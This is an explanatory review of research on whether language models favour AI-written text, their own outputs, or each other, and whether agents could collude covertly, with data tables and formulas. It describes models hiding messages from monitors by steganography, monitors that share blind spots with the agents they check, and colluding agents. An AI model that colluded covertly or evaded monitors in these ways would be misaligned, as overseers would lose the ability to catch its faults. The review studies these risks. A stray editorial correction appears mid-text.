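# In-group preference and covert collusion among language models: the evidence and what it shows

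## What would show that AI systems side with one another?

A language model shows in-group preference when it favours another AI system because both belong to the same group, regardless of what that system has to offer. AI agents collude covertly when they coordinate towards a shared goal and hide the coordination from the people responsible for them. Researchers have looked for both by having models choose between human-written and machine-written text, share out points among agents, and check one another's work. Some of the results have added to the worry that AI systems might come to act together, as a class, against humans. How far the results bear on that worry depends on what each experiment measured, because "siding with one another" can mean anything from sharing a taste in prose to conspiring.

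A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model with a task and tools that let it do things like send messages, run code or spend money, and it chooses each step based on the last one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more such agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact by sending messages or changing a shared environment.

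Operators often run many copies of one model at once. The copies have the same trained parameters, but each works from its own conversation. Two copies can therefore reach the same decision without communicating. A model family is a set of models from one developer or lineage, which tend to share training data and methods. A monitor is a person or model that checks what an agent does. When the monitor is a copy of the agent it checks, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether it missed a problem because of a shared blind spot or ignored it as a deliberate favour.

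### Favour that follows membership

Social psychologists have faced a version of this problem. Members of a real group usually share interests, a history or acquaintances, and any of these could explain why they favour each other. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tried to remove all of these and see whether any favouritism remained.

In the procedure that Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe in *Minimal Group Effect*, participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned them to groups at random, but privately told each participant that their group was based on their answers. Each participant then divided money between two others, whom they knew only by code number and group, and received none of it themselves.

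Participants chose from tables of paired payments, which let the researchers distinguish several motives. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016) gives an example with two options: 12 points for a member of one's own group and 11 for an outsider, or 11 and 9. The first option gives one's own group more, has the larger total and is more equal, so only someone who wants their group to be further ahead would choose the second. Tajfel and colleagues found that the wish to widen the gap had the clearest effect on how participants divided the money, even when it meant less for their own group, though fairness also influenced their choices.

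Another possible explanation remained, which was that people who both liked Klee might favour each other just because they were alike in a small way. Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by openly assigning people to groups at random, and participants still favoured their own group. They did so considerably more than participants whom the experimenters had sorted by similarity without ever using the word "group", so membership had a larger effect than similarity.

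For language models, the most important comparison is between favoring a text because a machine wrote it and favoring it because it resembles machine writing. These are hard to separate because text written by a machine usually also resembles what another machine would have written. Some experiments make them harder to separate by design. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces arbitrary labels with similarity between the personas that agents play, so an agent that trusts its "in-group" may be responding only to similarity.

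The finding in humans is robust. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found in-group favouritism in every country they studied, though its size varied considerably. The reason for it is less certain. Participants may favour fellow members because they expect favours in return, and Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, point to work suggesting that nobody can fully separate that expectation from the effect of the category itself. Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, answered that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of how they should behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did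 not always conform to it.

A language model's training text is full of human partisanship and very probably includes accounts of Tajfel's experiment on group favouritism, so a prompt that names two groups may simply lead the model to reproduce the familiar result. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, partly tested this on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In most runs, eight agents were split at random into groups with names such as Blue and Gold, and divided ten points at a time between a member of their own group and an outsider. On GPT-4.1 mini, the group label alone added 6.23 points of favouritism when the agent could keep nothing for itself, but only 1.84 when it could keep points. In the second case the agent kept about four points, which left only six to divide. The same proportional favouritism over six points would still have come to about 3.7, so the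 smaller pool explains only part of the drop.

The play that agents had seen affected their favouritism more than their group labels did. After ten rounds, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models showed about 3.5 to 8 points more favouritism than the label alone produced. When Chen wrote a false history in which an agent's group had favoured the other side, all fifteen models favoured the other side too. In live play, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points almost evenly whatever the label, though Astra took sides after a scripted history of polarised play. The size of the effect is sensitive to wording (one change to the prompt eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini), but its direction held on the stronger models. This looks more like conformity to local custom than loyalty to a group, which would not have reversed so easily.

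### Five claims

People who argue about whether AI systems side with one another are usually defending or attacking one of these:

1. Models have a common taste for machine-written text.
2. Models favour AI systems because they are AI systems.
3. Models can coordinate covertly when someone asks them to.
4. Models coordinate covertly when nobody has asked.
5. AI systems of different makers act together against humans.

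The claims grow more alarming down the list, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. Agents could collude because each of them gains by it, without preferring machine-written text or favoring AI systems as such. So evidence against a shared preference for machine-written text would not refute collusion, and evidence for that preference would not establish any of the later claims.

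A language model that chooses machine-written text over human-written text may simply be choosing the better text, so its choices need to be compared with people's. Suppose a shop has two advertisements for a bicycle lamp, one written by the owner and one by a language model. A model asked to choose between them, the selector, picks the machine-written one. The shop then asks people to choose as well. Over many such pairs, people pick the machine's version 60% of the time and the selector picks it 75% of the time. Researchers call this 15-point difference AI–AI bias, which Laurito and colleagues set out to measure in a 2025 study. It would support the claim that the models have a common taste.

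They would not show that the selector's choice depends on who wrote the text. The selector may never have represented the author, and may just respond to smoothness or order of presentation. The shop could check by swapping the bylines, labeling the owner's text as written by an AI and the machine's text as written by the owner. If the selector still chooses the same wording, the taste explanation stands, but if its choice follows the byline, then authorship affects the choice.

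A selector that prefers text labelled "written by an AI" might be treating the label as a sign of fewer mistakes. Evidence that models favour AI systems as such has to come from cases where the label carries no information about quality, or where the selector already has that information and favours the AI anyway. Experiments with people ruled out the quality explanation by assigning groups openly at random.

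Favouritism between groups of agents is not enough to show that AI systems side with one another either. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave 64 agents an allocation task modelled on Tajfel's. With two groups of agents, each favoured its own. When the instructions described the other group as entirely human, the bias disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the agents preferred AI systems to humans. The researchers think the models have learnt a norm of treating humans well that suppresses the bias. If so, the result depends on the norm being active.

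### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Coordination on request shows that models are capable of coordinating, but not that they have a propensity to, meaning a tendency to do it unasked.

The selector in the shop illustrates both. Suppose the owner asks it to choose whichever advertisement an AI wrote. If it chooses correctly, it can recognise machine-written text and has followed an instruction, which is not bias. Now suppose the owner asks it to choose the advertisement that will sell more lamps. If it favours the machine's version more than its merits warrant, that is a propensity, though this alone does not show whether the cause is a taste for that style of writing or a preference for AI systems. Success at the first task does not show whether the selector has such a propensity. Failure would still be informative, because a selector that cannot recognise machine-written text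 cannot favour it for being machine-written unless someone labels it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with θ, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A higher θ never lowers the chance of success. The formula for a propensity multiplies two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity lies between the two limits.

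Their illustration is a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight liking for red makes it choose wrongly, but with $200 in the blue pot, only a strong liking does. The same method would measure the strength of favouritism in the shop. The owner could make the machine's advertisement worse step by step, first dull, then vague, then wrong about the battery life, until the selector stops choosing it. A preference that only breaks ties is very different from one that survives a false statement about the product, and a single percentage may not show which one an experiment has found.

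Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also complain that many existing tests mix propensity with capability, and that many ask what a model would do without putting it in a situation where its choice has consequences. The first mistake is easy to make, because a selector too weak to notice the error about the battery will look partial to AI even if it has no such preference.

One way round both faults is to give the model a real opportunity. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares what models say about themselves with what they do, includes *Strangers to Themselves* (2026)

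[Correction: the paragraph just above broke off with a repeated title. Please delete it and use the next one in its place.]

A test can avoid both faults by giving the model a real opportunity to break a rule. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a simulated service desk where a written policy forbids certain changes to a customer's records but the software doesn't block them. The test counts a violation only when the assistant makes such a change. Because the software allows the change, a violation reflects what the model tends to do.

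### From coordination to a common front

The claim that models can coordinate covertly on request is the easiest of the five to test. Researchers ask one model to hide a message in ordinary-looking text (steganography) and another to recover it while a monitor reads the exchange. If the receiver recovers the message far more often than chance and the monitor misses it, the models can coordinate covertly. But because they were told to do so, the result doesn't show disloyalty to anyone.

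To show unprompted collusion, an experiment must not ask the agents for coordination or secrecy, and it must give them an honest way to finish their task so that collusion is a choice. Many experiments fall between prompted and unprompted collusion, such as those where the prompt never mentions collusion but sets a goal that only collusion can reach. Finding no sign of collusion is also weak evidence that there was none. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide coordination in exchanges that look benign even to an observer who sees every message, and that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Testing models one at a time therefore cannot settle whether they would collude.

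Even if agents do collude unasked, joint action against humans would be a further step. Pricing agents that quietly keep prices high cheat customers but enrich their owners. Copies of one model that cheat together on a test may be doing so only to raise their score. Evidence that AI systems side with one another would have to show systems from different makers giving up something their own tasks or owners required, for the benefit of AI systems in general and at human expense. It would also have to show that they coordinated, since similar training can lead many systems to act alike without any contact.

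The minimal group experiments offer only loose guidance here. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, found no significant in-group bias when people were divided into three groups instead of two. This might suggest that a world with several AI makers, plus humans, has too many divisions for any one to dominate, but Chen found that the effect of a bare label on GPT-4.1 mini did not change with the number of groups. Favouring one's own group is also different from harming others. Otten reports that categorisation alone had no reliable effect on how people handed out punishments, although Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe later findings on this as mixed.

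## Do language models choose machine-written text over human writing?

The main evidence that language models prefer machine-written text comes from an experiment in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), modelled on studies of job discrimination. In those studies, researchers send employers the same application under different names. Carlsson and Rooth, for example, sent Swedish employers applications under either a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding name, so a systematic difference in the replies had to come from the name. *AI–AI bias* tested language models instead of employers and varied the writing style instead of the name. Each model chose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

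Laurito and colleagues did not tell the models who had written either description, or test whether the models could tell. The experiment therefore provides direct evidence about whether models share a taste in writing, but only indirect evidence about whether they favour AI systems as such.

### How the experiment worked

Laurito and colleagues used descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human-written texts were the shop's own descriptions, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote competing versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model then acted as a selector and judged text from all five, including its own.

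For products and papers, the researchers tried to give the generator the same facts the human writer had used. GPT-4 first reduced each product description to a list of features, leaving out the promotional prose, and the generator wrote a new description from the title and that list. For each paper, the generator received the full text without the abstract. Its abstracts were initially two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers added an instruction about length, which made the lengths roughly equal.

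The film summaries were less well matched. The generator received only the title and year, so it relied on what it had learnt about the film in training. Its summary could therefore differ from Wikipedia's in the events it described as well as in how it told them, and a selector might prefer one summary for either reason.

The researchers then asked each selector, as a person might ask an assistant, to recommend one of two products, choose one of two papers for a literature review, or recommend one of two films to buy. The selector answered in its own words, and a second query extracted its choice. If the answer contained no clear choice, the researchers dropped that trial. They showed every pair twice, once in each order.

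The models were always asked to choose an item, not to judge the writing. This matters most for the products, because both descriptions are of the same product, and more polished text is not evidence that a bicycle lamp is brighter. A model that consistently recommends the lamp with the machine-written description is either treating style as evidence about the lamp or following a preference unrelated to its task.

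### What models and people chose

The researchers also had people choose between the human descriptions and descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written description, and the last column gives the AI–AI bias.

| Generator | Items | Models | People | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | +53 |
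| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The product result is by far the strongest. Models usually chose the product with the machine-written description, while people usually chose the one with the human-written description. The gaps are much smaller for papers and films, and there is essentially none for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

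Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, independently recalculated the results for all 75 combinations of generator, selector and item type from the public records, and every one matched the published value. The records contain 93 papers in each run, not 100. For products, each of the five selectors chose the machine-written description more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so the result doesn't come from one unusual selector.

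Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste or each prefer their own text. The re-analysis mainly tested for a preference by each model for its own text, and did not detect one. The recalculation uses only public counts, so anyone can repeat it to check it.

### Why the human comparison matters

Models chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract 78% of the time and people chose it 61% of the time, so only the 17-point difference needs an explanation other than good writing.

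Laurito and colleagues argue that any real sign of quality in the machine's prose should influence people too. If so, the share of human choices that favor the machine's text is a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference is due to quality. Comparing models with people also separates a bias peculiar to models from an appeal that machine-written prose might have for everyone.

This upper limit holds only if people notice everything relevant that a model could notice. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, conceded that models might detect signs of quality in a product listing that people miss. That seems unlikely for the products, since the machine wrote its description from a list of features taken from the human one, which left little extra to detect. It is more plausible for papers, because an abstract is a sample of how the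 paper is written, so its style can be fair evidence about the paper. For this reason, the 2024 version called the evidence from papers inconclusive. The 2025 article counts the paper results as further evidence of bias, because models still chose the machine-written abstracts more often than people did.

Subtracting the human share also means that people's dislike of machine-written text raises the models' bias score. Someone with no preference would choose the product with the machine-written description half the time. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, models were 16 percentage points above that and people were 21 below it, so more than half of the 37-point gap comes from people avoiding the machine's text. A model that ignored style completely would still have scored 21 points of AI–AI bias. With GPT-4's descriptions, the models' choices account for most of the gap (39 of 53 points).

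If the gap between a model's choices and people's choices comes from people's dislikes, it still matters to anyone who lets a model shop for them, because the model will make choices they would not. But it is much weaker evidence that the model favors any kind of text.

### How good was the human baseline?

Thirteen research assistants made the human choices, six for each type of item. Laurito and colleagues hired them through an online job board, sought a range of backgrounds, and did not tell them which text was machine-written. Laurito and colleagues describe this part of the study as preliminary.

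With only six human judges, the smaller gaps are doubtful. If the six had divided the film pairs equally and one of them had chosen GPT-4's summary every time instead of 58% of the time, the group's rate would have risen by seven points, more than half of the 12-point gap. A single judge could not have shifted the 53-point gap for products by nearly as large a fraction.

The assistants also spent no money and had no use for the products, whereas a real buyer who needs a bicycle lamp might check the battery life and ignore the prose. It's hard to guess which way this would move the results. Real buyers might care less about style and so avoid machine-written descriptions less than the assistants did, which would shrink the gap.

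The comparison between people and models also depends on how undecided answers are counted. The human assistants could say they had no preference, but the models were told to choose. In the 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues kept the undecided answers in the total. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the machine's text 94 times out of 322, or 29%, and expressed no preference 42 times. A model with no preference would choose the machine's text about half the time. Splitting people's undecided answers in the same way would raise their share from 29% to 36% for the product descriptions, and from 46% to 53% for GPT-3.5's abstracts in the same version.

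The 2025 article gives the same 29% for GPT-3.5's products. If it also counted undecided answers this way, several points of the gaps in the table come from the counting method. The product results would change little without this effect, but it could account for much of the 11-point gap on GPT-3.5's abstracts.

Other studies suggest that no single human baseline would work for every kind of text. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters put GPT-4o's and GPT-5's replies to people seeking advice on Reddit clearly above the most popular human comments, even though they flagged the machine replies as AI-generated far more often. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated a GPT model's plans for handling research data above human-written ones, but rated Llama's about the same as the human ones. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific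 Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer scientific text that a model had improved, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting, although they preferred the original in a substantial number of cases.

So people do not generally dislike machine-written text. The assistants' product choices apply only to those listings and those two generators. A study of advice or data plans that used the 29% or 36% as its human baseline would find a bias even though people and models may well agree there.

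### Models that choose by position

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3.1 chose the first product listed in 73% of trials, and GPT-4 chose the first film in 73% of trials. Qwen2.5 favoured the second paper, choosing the first in only 40% of trials.

Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring either writer, but it also pulls the measured share towards 50%. Suppose that order decides 80% of a selector's choices. The machine's text comes first in half of the trials, so it wins half of those choices. In the other 20%, the selector responds to the text, and the machine's version wins 90% of the time. The measured share is

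0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

Laurito and colleagues use this example to argue that their results may understate the bias, because a measured preference of 58% could hide a true one of up to 90%. Their argument is correct for the choices where the text made a difference, but those are only one in five in the example. The selector might have no preference at all in the rest, and the experiment can't show what it would have chosen there without its habit. For a seller whose listing appears in a random position, the relevant chance is 58%.

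Żatuchin estimated how often the order of the texts decided the choice, using 27 runs for which the public records include positions. Żatuchin counted an item as decided by order if the selector chose the same position in both orders, and so chose a different text each time. Such items made up 8% to 84% of a run, with a median of 40%. Removing them changed a run's share by 14.5 points on average, and by 42 at most.

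These figures also help indicate how strong the preference is. When swapping the order of two texts reverses a selector's choice, its preference for either text was weaker than its bias toward a position. Many of the choices for machine-written text may have been closer to breaking a tie than to overriding a real difference. Laurito and colleagues did not make the machine-written version steadily worse, which would have tested this.

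One film result also varied widely between runs. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs of the same prompts, and chose GPT-4's version 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. It failed to give a valid choice in 22, 94 and 142 of the 500 trials, and the published figure comes from the run with the most failures. This much variation was unusual, as the median spread across repeated runs was 1.2 points. But because the human gap is only 12 points and the summaries may differ in content, I'd put little weight on the film results.

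The wording of the selection prompt is another possible source of error. Laurito and colleagues tried several prompts for writing the descriptions, but used only one selection prompt for each type of item. In the 2024 version, they told the selector to choose a product even if the options were more or less identical. A selector told to compare specifications, or to report when it found no difference, might have chosen quite differently.

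### Does the style matter, or the author?

In a letter to the journal that published the experiment, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) praised the work but questioned its comparison with discrimination between groups. The Swedish employers learned something about the applicant from a name, whereas the models saw no label and may have responded only to surface regularities in the prose.

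Yu also suggested that some of the preference might reflect real differences in quality. Models produce fluent, concise text, and human writing, especially by amateurs, can seem less polished even when the content is the same. Yu proposed adding human texts by experts or controlling for prose quality. Yu's last objection was that if developers train models to imitate effective communication, the models' preferences may reflect how effective a text is rather than prejudice, and it is unclear whether the remedy is to correct the models or to give more people access to them.

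Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reply to Yu et al* that much of the human text was already expert work, because online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. They added that they had defined AI–AI bias as how much more models prefer machine text than humans do, precisely because machine text might communicate better.

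I think this answers the objection about quality only in part. Sellers often hire professionals, but that doesn't show that professionals wrote these 109 listings. The human comparison is the better reply. It is strong for products, since the human assistants saw the same supposedly unpolished descriptions and mostly preferred them. The reply is weaker for papers, because the assistants preferred GPT-4's abstracts even though academics wrote the human ones, and the remaining gap depends on a small group of judges.

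Kulveit and colleagues asked who the communication is supposed to be effective for. If the aim is no longer to inform people, one could say that models communicate more effectively with AI agents than people do. But this would restate the risk that worried them, that people who don't write like a model will lose out when models make the choices.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on the role of authorship. Kulveit and colleagues said that identity was mostly a useful way to understand the design and its implications. They accepted that one could instead describe the models as reacting to a characteristic AI style, through something like a halo effect, in which a preference for the prose carries over to the product. They still consider this a defect, because style is poor evidence about a product and the bias harms human sellers in the same way whatever its cause.

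A seller who loses a sale because of a halo effect is harmed as much as one who loses it to favouritism, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is style, a person could remove the disadvantage by imitating the machine's prose, and a machine that wrote like a person would lose its advantage. If models favour AI authors as such, neither change would make a difference once the model making the choice knew who had written each text.

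*Style over Substance?* (2026) adds some support for the stylistic explanation. It had models review versions of research papers with the same research content but different wording, and found that linguistic features alone could change the outcome of a review. The result doesn't show that style accounts for the whole gap on products.

Laurito and colleagues left open whether the models were reacting to stylistic signs of a writer's race, class, gender or nationality. Human text sometimes contains such signs, e.g. a regional turn of phrase or the grammar of a second language, while machine text tends to lack them. If models mark down text with those features, machine-written descriptions will win more often. In this experiment, a familiar prejudice against some groups of people would then look like a bias against people in general.

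Laurito and colleagues expect that prejudice about dialect or nationality and some more general difference between human and machine prose both play a part, but their data can't separate the two. An experiment could separate them by adding markers of dialect or nationality to machine-written descriptions and removing them from human ones. If models then favored the descriptions without the markers, prejudice would be the better explanation.

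### Have later studies found the same preference?

The five models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a full rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), returned to the original setting of job applications and used mostly 2024 models.

Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. They then showed the same model only the two summaries and asked it to choose the stronger. After controlling for features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, they found that the larger models had a bias of between 67% and 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the difference between the two selection rates,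 so 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

Measurable features of a text don't fully capture its quality, so the study also used 18 human annotators. Three people judged each comparison, with 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators had judged the human version better. This is more persuasive than the statistical controls because the models' choices went against human judgements of the same pairs. But the number of judges was again small. Since each model compared human text only with its own, this part of the study also can't show whether it would have favoured another model's summary as much.

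Instructions reduced the preference. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumés and to focus on the quality of the content. The bias fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. They think the instructions disrupted the models' recognition of their own writing. That may be so, but the instruction to focus on content could have made the models pay less attention to style even if they never recognised their own writing.

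Smaller models showed less bias. It was 28% for Mistral 7B and about 12% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, while a one-billion-parameter Llama model showed none in the expected direction. I wouldn't use this trend to predict whether the much more capable models of 2026 have a stronger or weaker preference. More capable models may simply be more sensitive to differences between texts, including real ones, and developers have since changed how they train models.

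Studies of peer review have had more mixed results. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by models than to papers written by people. People then compared the 15 pairs of papers with the largest score differences, and judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine's better in 33.3%. Models and people did disagree, but selecting the pairs this way probably exaggerates how often they would disagree overall.

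*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found no such favouritism in peer review. The study compared ratings from fully machine-written reviews and human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The papers included 60 whose authors had used a language model and 480 whose authors had not. The models appeared to favour papers written with AI help because they were more lenient in general and such papers were more common among the weaker submissions. Among accepted papers alone, the apparent favouritism disappeared.

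This finding is compatible with the product result. AI-aided papers still contain a lot of human work, and a reviewer rating one paper at a time has no matched alternative to compare it with, so a small preference for style could easily go unnoticed. But the finding does show how the mix of items being judged can create an apparent bias towards machine-written text. Laurito and colleagues avoided that problem by pairing two descriptions of the same item.

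*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested newer models as shoppers. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shopped in a simulated store with eight products, and another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to them. The rewriting model could see how often the buyer had chosen each competitor. A gain in sales would therefore show that a model can tailor a description to an AI buyer, but not that the buyer prefers machine-written text that hasn't been optimised to appeal to it.

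## Do models prefer their own text, or machine-written text in general?

Each of the five models in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues judged descriptions written by all five, so the results can also show whether a model favours its own writing. If GPT-4 favoured only GPT-4's prose and Llama only Llama's, the preference for machine-written text would differ from model to model, and a seller would need to know which model was choosing the product. Alternatively, all five might favour the same texts. In a preprint from October 2026, Żatuchin used the published results to distinguish between these possibilities.

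### Separating self-preference from attractive writing

A model may often choose its own text over human text for reasons other than having written it. Suppose model A chooses its own descriptions over human ones 90% of the time, and model B's over human ones 70% of the time. Model B chooses A's descriptions over human ones 80% of the time, and its own 60% of the time. Both models choose A's descriptions 20 points more often than B's, and A chooses machine-written descriptions 10 points more often than B does, whichever model wrote them. These two differences account for all four rates without self-preference, although A's rates alone would suggest it.

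Żatuchin applied the same reasoning to the grids of five generators and five selectors. The share of trials in which selector j chose generator i's text over the human text is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij.

Here μ is a constant, a_i is the general appeal of generator i's text, and b_j is selector j's general tendency to choose machine-written text. The bracket equals 1 when the generator and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ, the own-model premium, applies only on the diagonal of the grid, where a model judges its own text. The last term, e_ij, is the unexplained remainder.

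Every model appears once on the diagonal as a generator and once as a selector, and equally often elsewhere. General appeal and general readiness therefore raise the average on and off the diagonal by the same amount, and γ is simply the difference between the two averages. In the example with models A and B, both averages are 75%, so γ is zero. For the real product descriptions, the five own-model cells average 0.788 and the other twenty average 0.775:

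γ = 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

The models chose their own product descriptions 1.3 percentage points more often than the other two effects predict.

### Could the premium be chance?

The two averages would rarely match exactly even if no model favoured its own text. To see how large a difference chance could produce, Żatuchin shuffled which selector counted as each generator's own model, for instance treating Llama as GPT-4's own selector and Mixtral as Llama's. There are 120 ways to match five selectors one-to-one with five generators, including the true one. If models favour their own text, the true matching should give a larger premium than nearly all the false ones.

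For products, 29 of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large as the true one, so p = 29/120 = 0.24. An arbitrary matching would do as well about a quarter of the time. The results for all three kinds of item were:

| Items | Own-model premium | p | 95% interval | Premium detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | 0.24 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Papers | −0.010 | 0.74 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.046 |
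| Films | +0.054 | 0.07 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.085 |
| All three | +0.019 | 0.14 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.034 |

The combined test had an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference premium of 3.4 points, but it can't rule out a premium of two points. Selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so self-preference could account for only a small part of that gap.

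Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, so the choice of statistical method deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic. An analysis based on individual trials puts the combined premium 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally count as strong evidence. Żatuchin rejected this analysis because the variance between cells exceeded what chance among trials would produce, by a factor of about four for products and seven for films. Some pairings of generator and selector therefore differ for reasons other than chance. Running thousands of trials measures those differences precisely but doesn't add to the five own-model cells in each grid.

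Choosing by position doesn't seem to have hidden an extra preference for models' own text either. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1's choices about its own product descriptions and 26% of its choices about other models', so Llama appeared to favour its own text by 19.5 points less than theirs. When Żatuchin removed the items that position had decided, Llama favoured its own text by 1.9 points. Across the four such comparisons that were possible from the records, removing those items hardly changed the result on average.

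The premium is largest for film summaries, where a model's preference for its own text is also hardest to interpret. The generators wrote the summaries from memory, so a selector may have favoured its own version because the plot details matched its own memory of the film, rather than because it preferred the prose.

### Recognising one's own writing

The idea that models favour their own text because they recognise it comes largely from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared one of its summaries with a summary by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own.

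For every pair of models, the two models' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If one model gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than the other model's, and the other gives its own a 55% chance, they can't both be right. Quality alone therefore couldn't explain the result. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

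GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, using summaries of 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Self-preference increased roughly in line with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship.

The researchers accept that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. A model trained to answer "which of these is yours?" may give the same answer to "which of these is better?", because both questions use the same pairs of texts. The original preferences were also unstable. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's, though the researchers averaged over both orders.

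Later work casts doubt on whether models can recognise their own text. According to Żatuchin, neither *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson and colleagues, 2024) nor *Know Thyself?* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) found consistent self-recognition across ten models. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model could still favour its own text for its style without recognising it.

### Bias or poor judgement?

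A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that have checkable answers. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was justified because their answers were better. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judging model had answered badly.

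That pattern could also arise if a model that can't solve a problem fails to detect wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measuring how much the judge's confidence in the inferior answer changed.

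On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average 54.1% chance of being better than a correct one. When another model's wrong answer replaced its own, Qwen still gave the wrong answer about a 34.1% chance, so only the remaining 20 points could be due to Qwen having written the answer. Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference in this comparison, giving its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance and other models' wrong answers about 37.6%.

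Roytburg and colleagues ran this comparison on 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, but some large biases remained. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 23.3 points, and the larger Qwen models also clearly favoured their own.

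The control may remove slightly too much. By Roytburg and colleagues' description, any model that failed on the same question could supply the replacement answer, including one from the judge's own family. If a Qwen model favours all Qwen answers, comparing its own answer with another Qwen model's would hide part of that preference.

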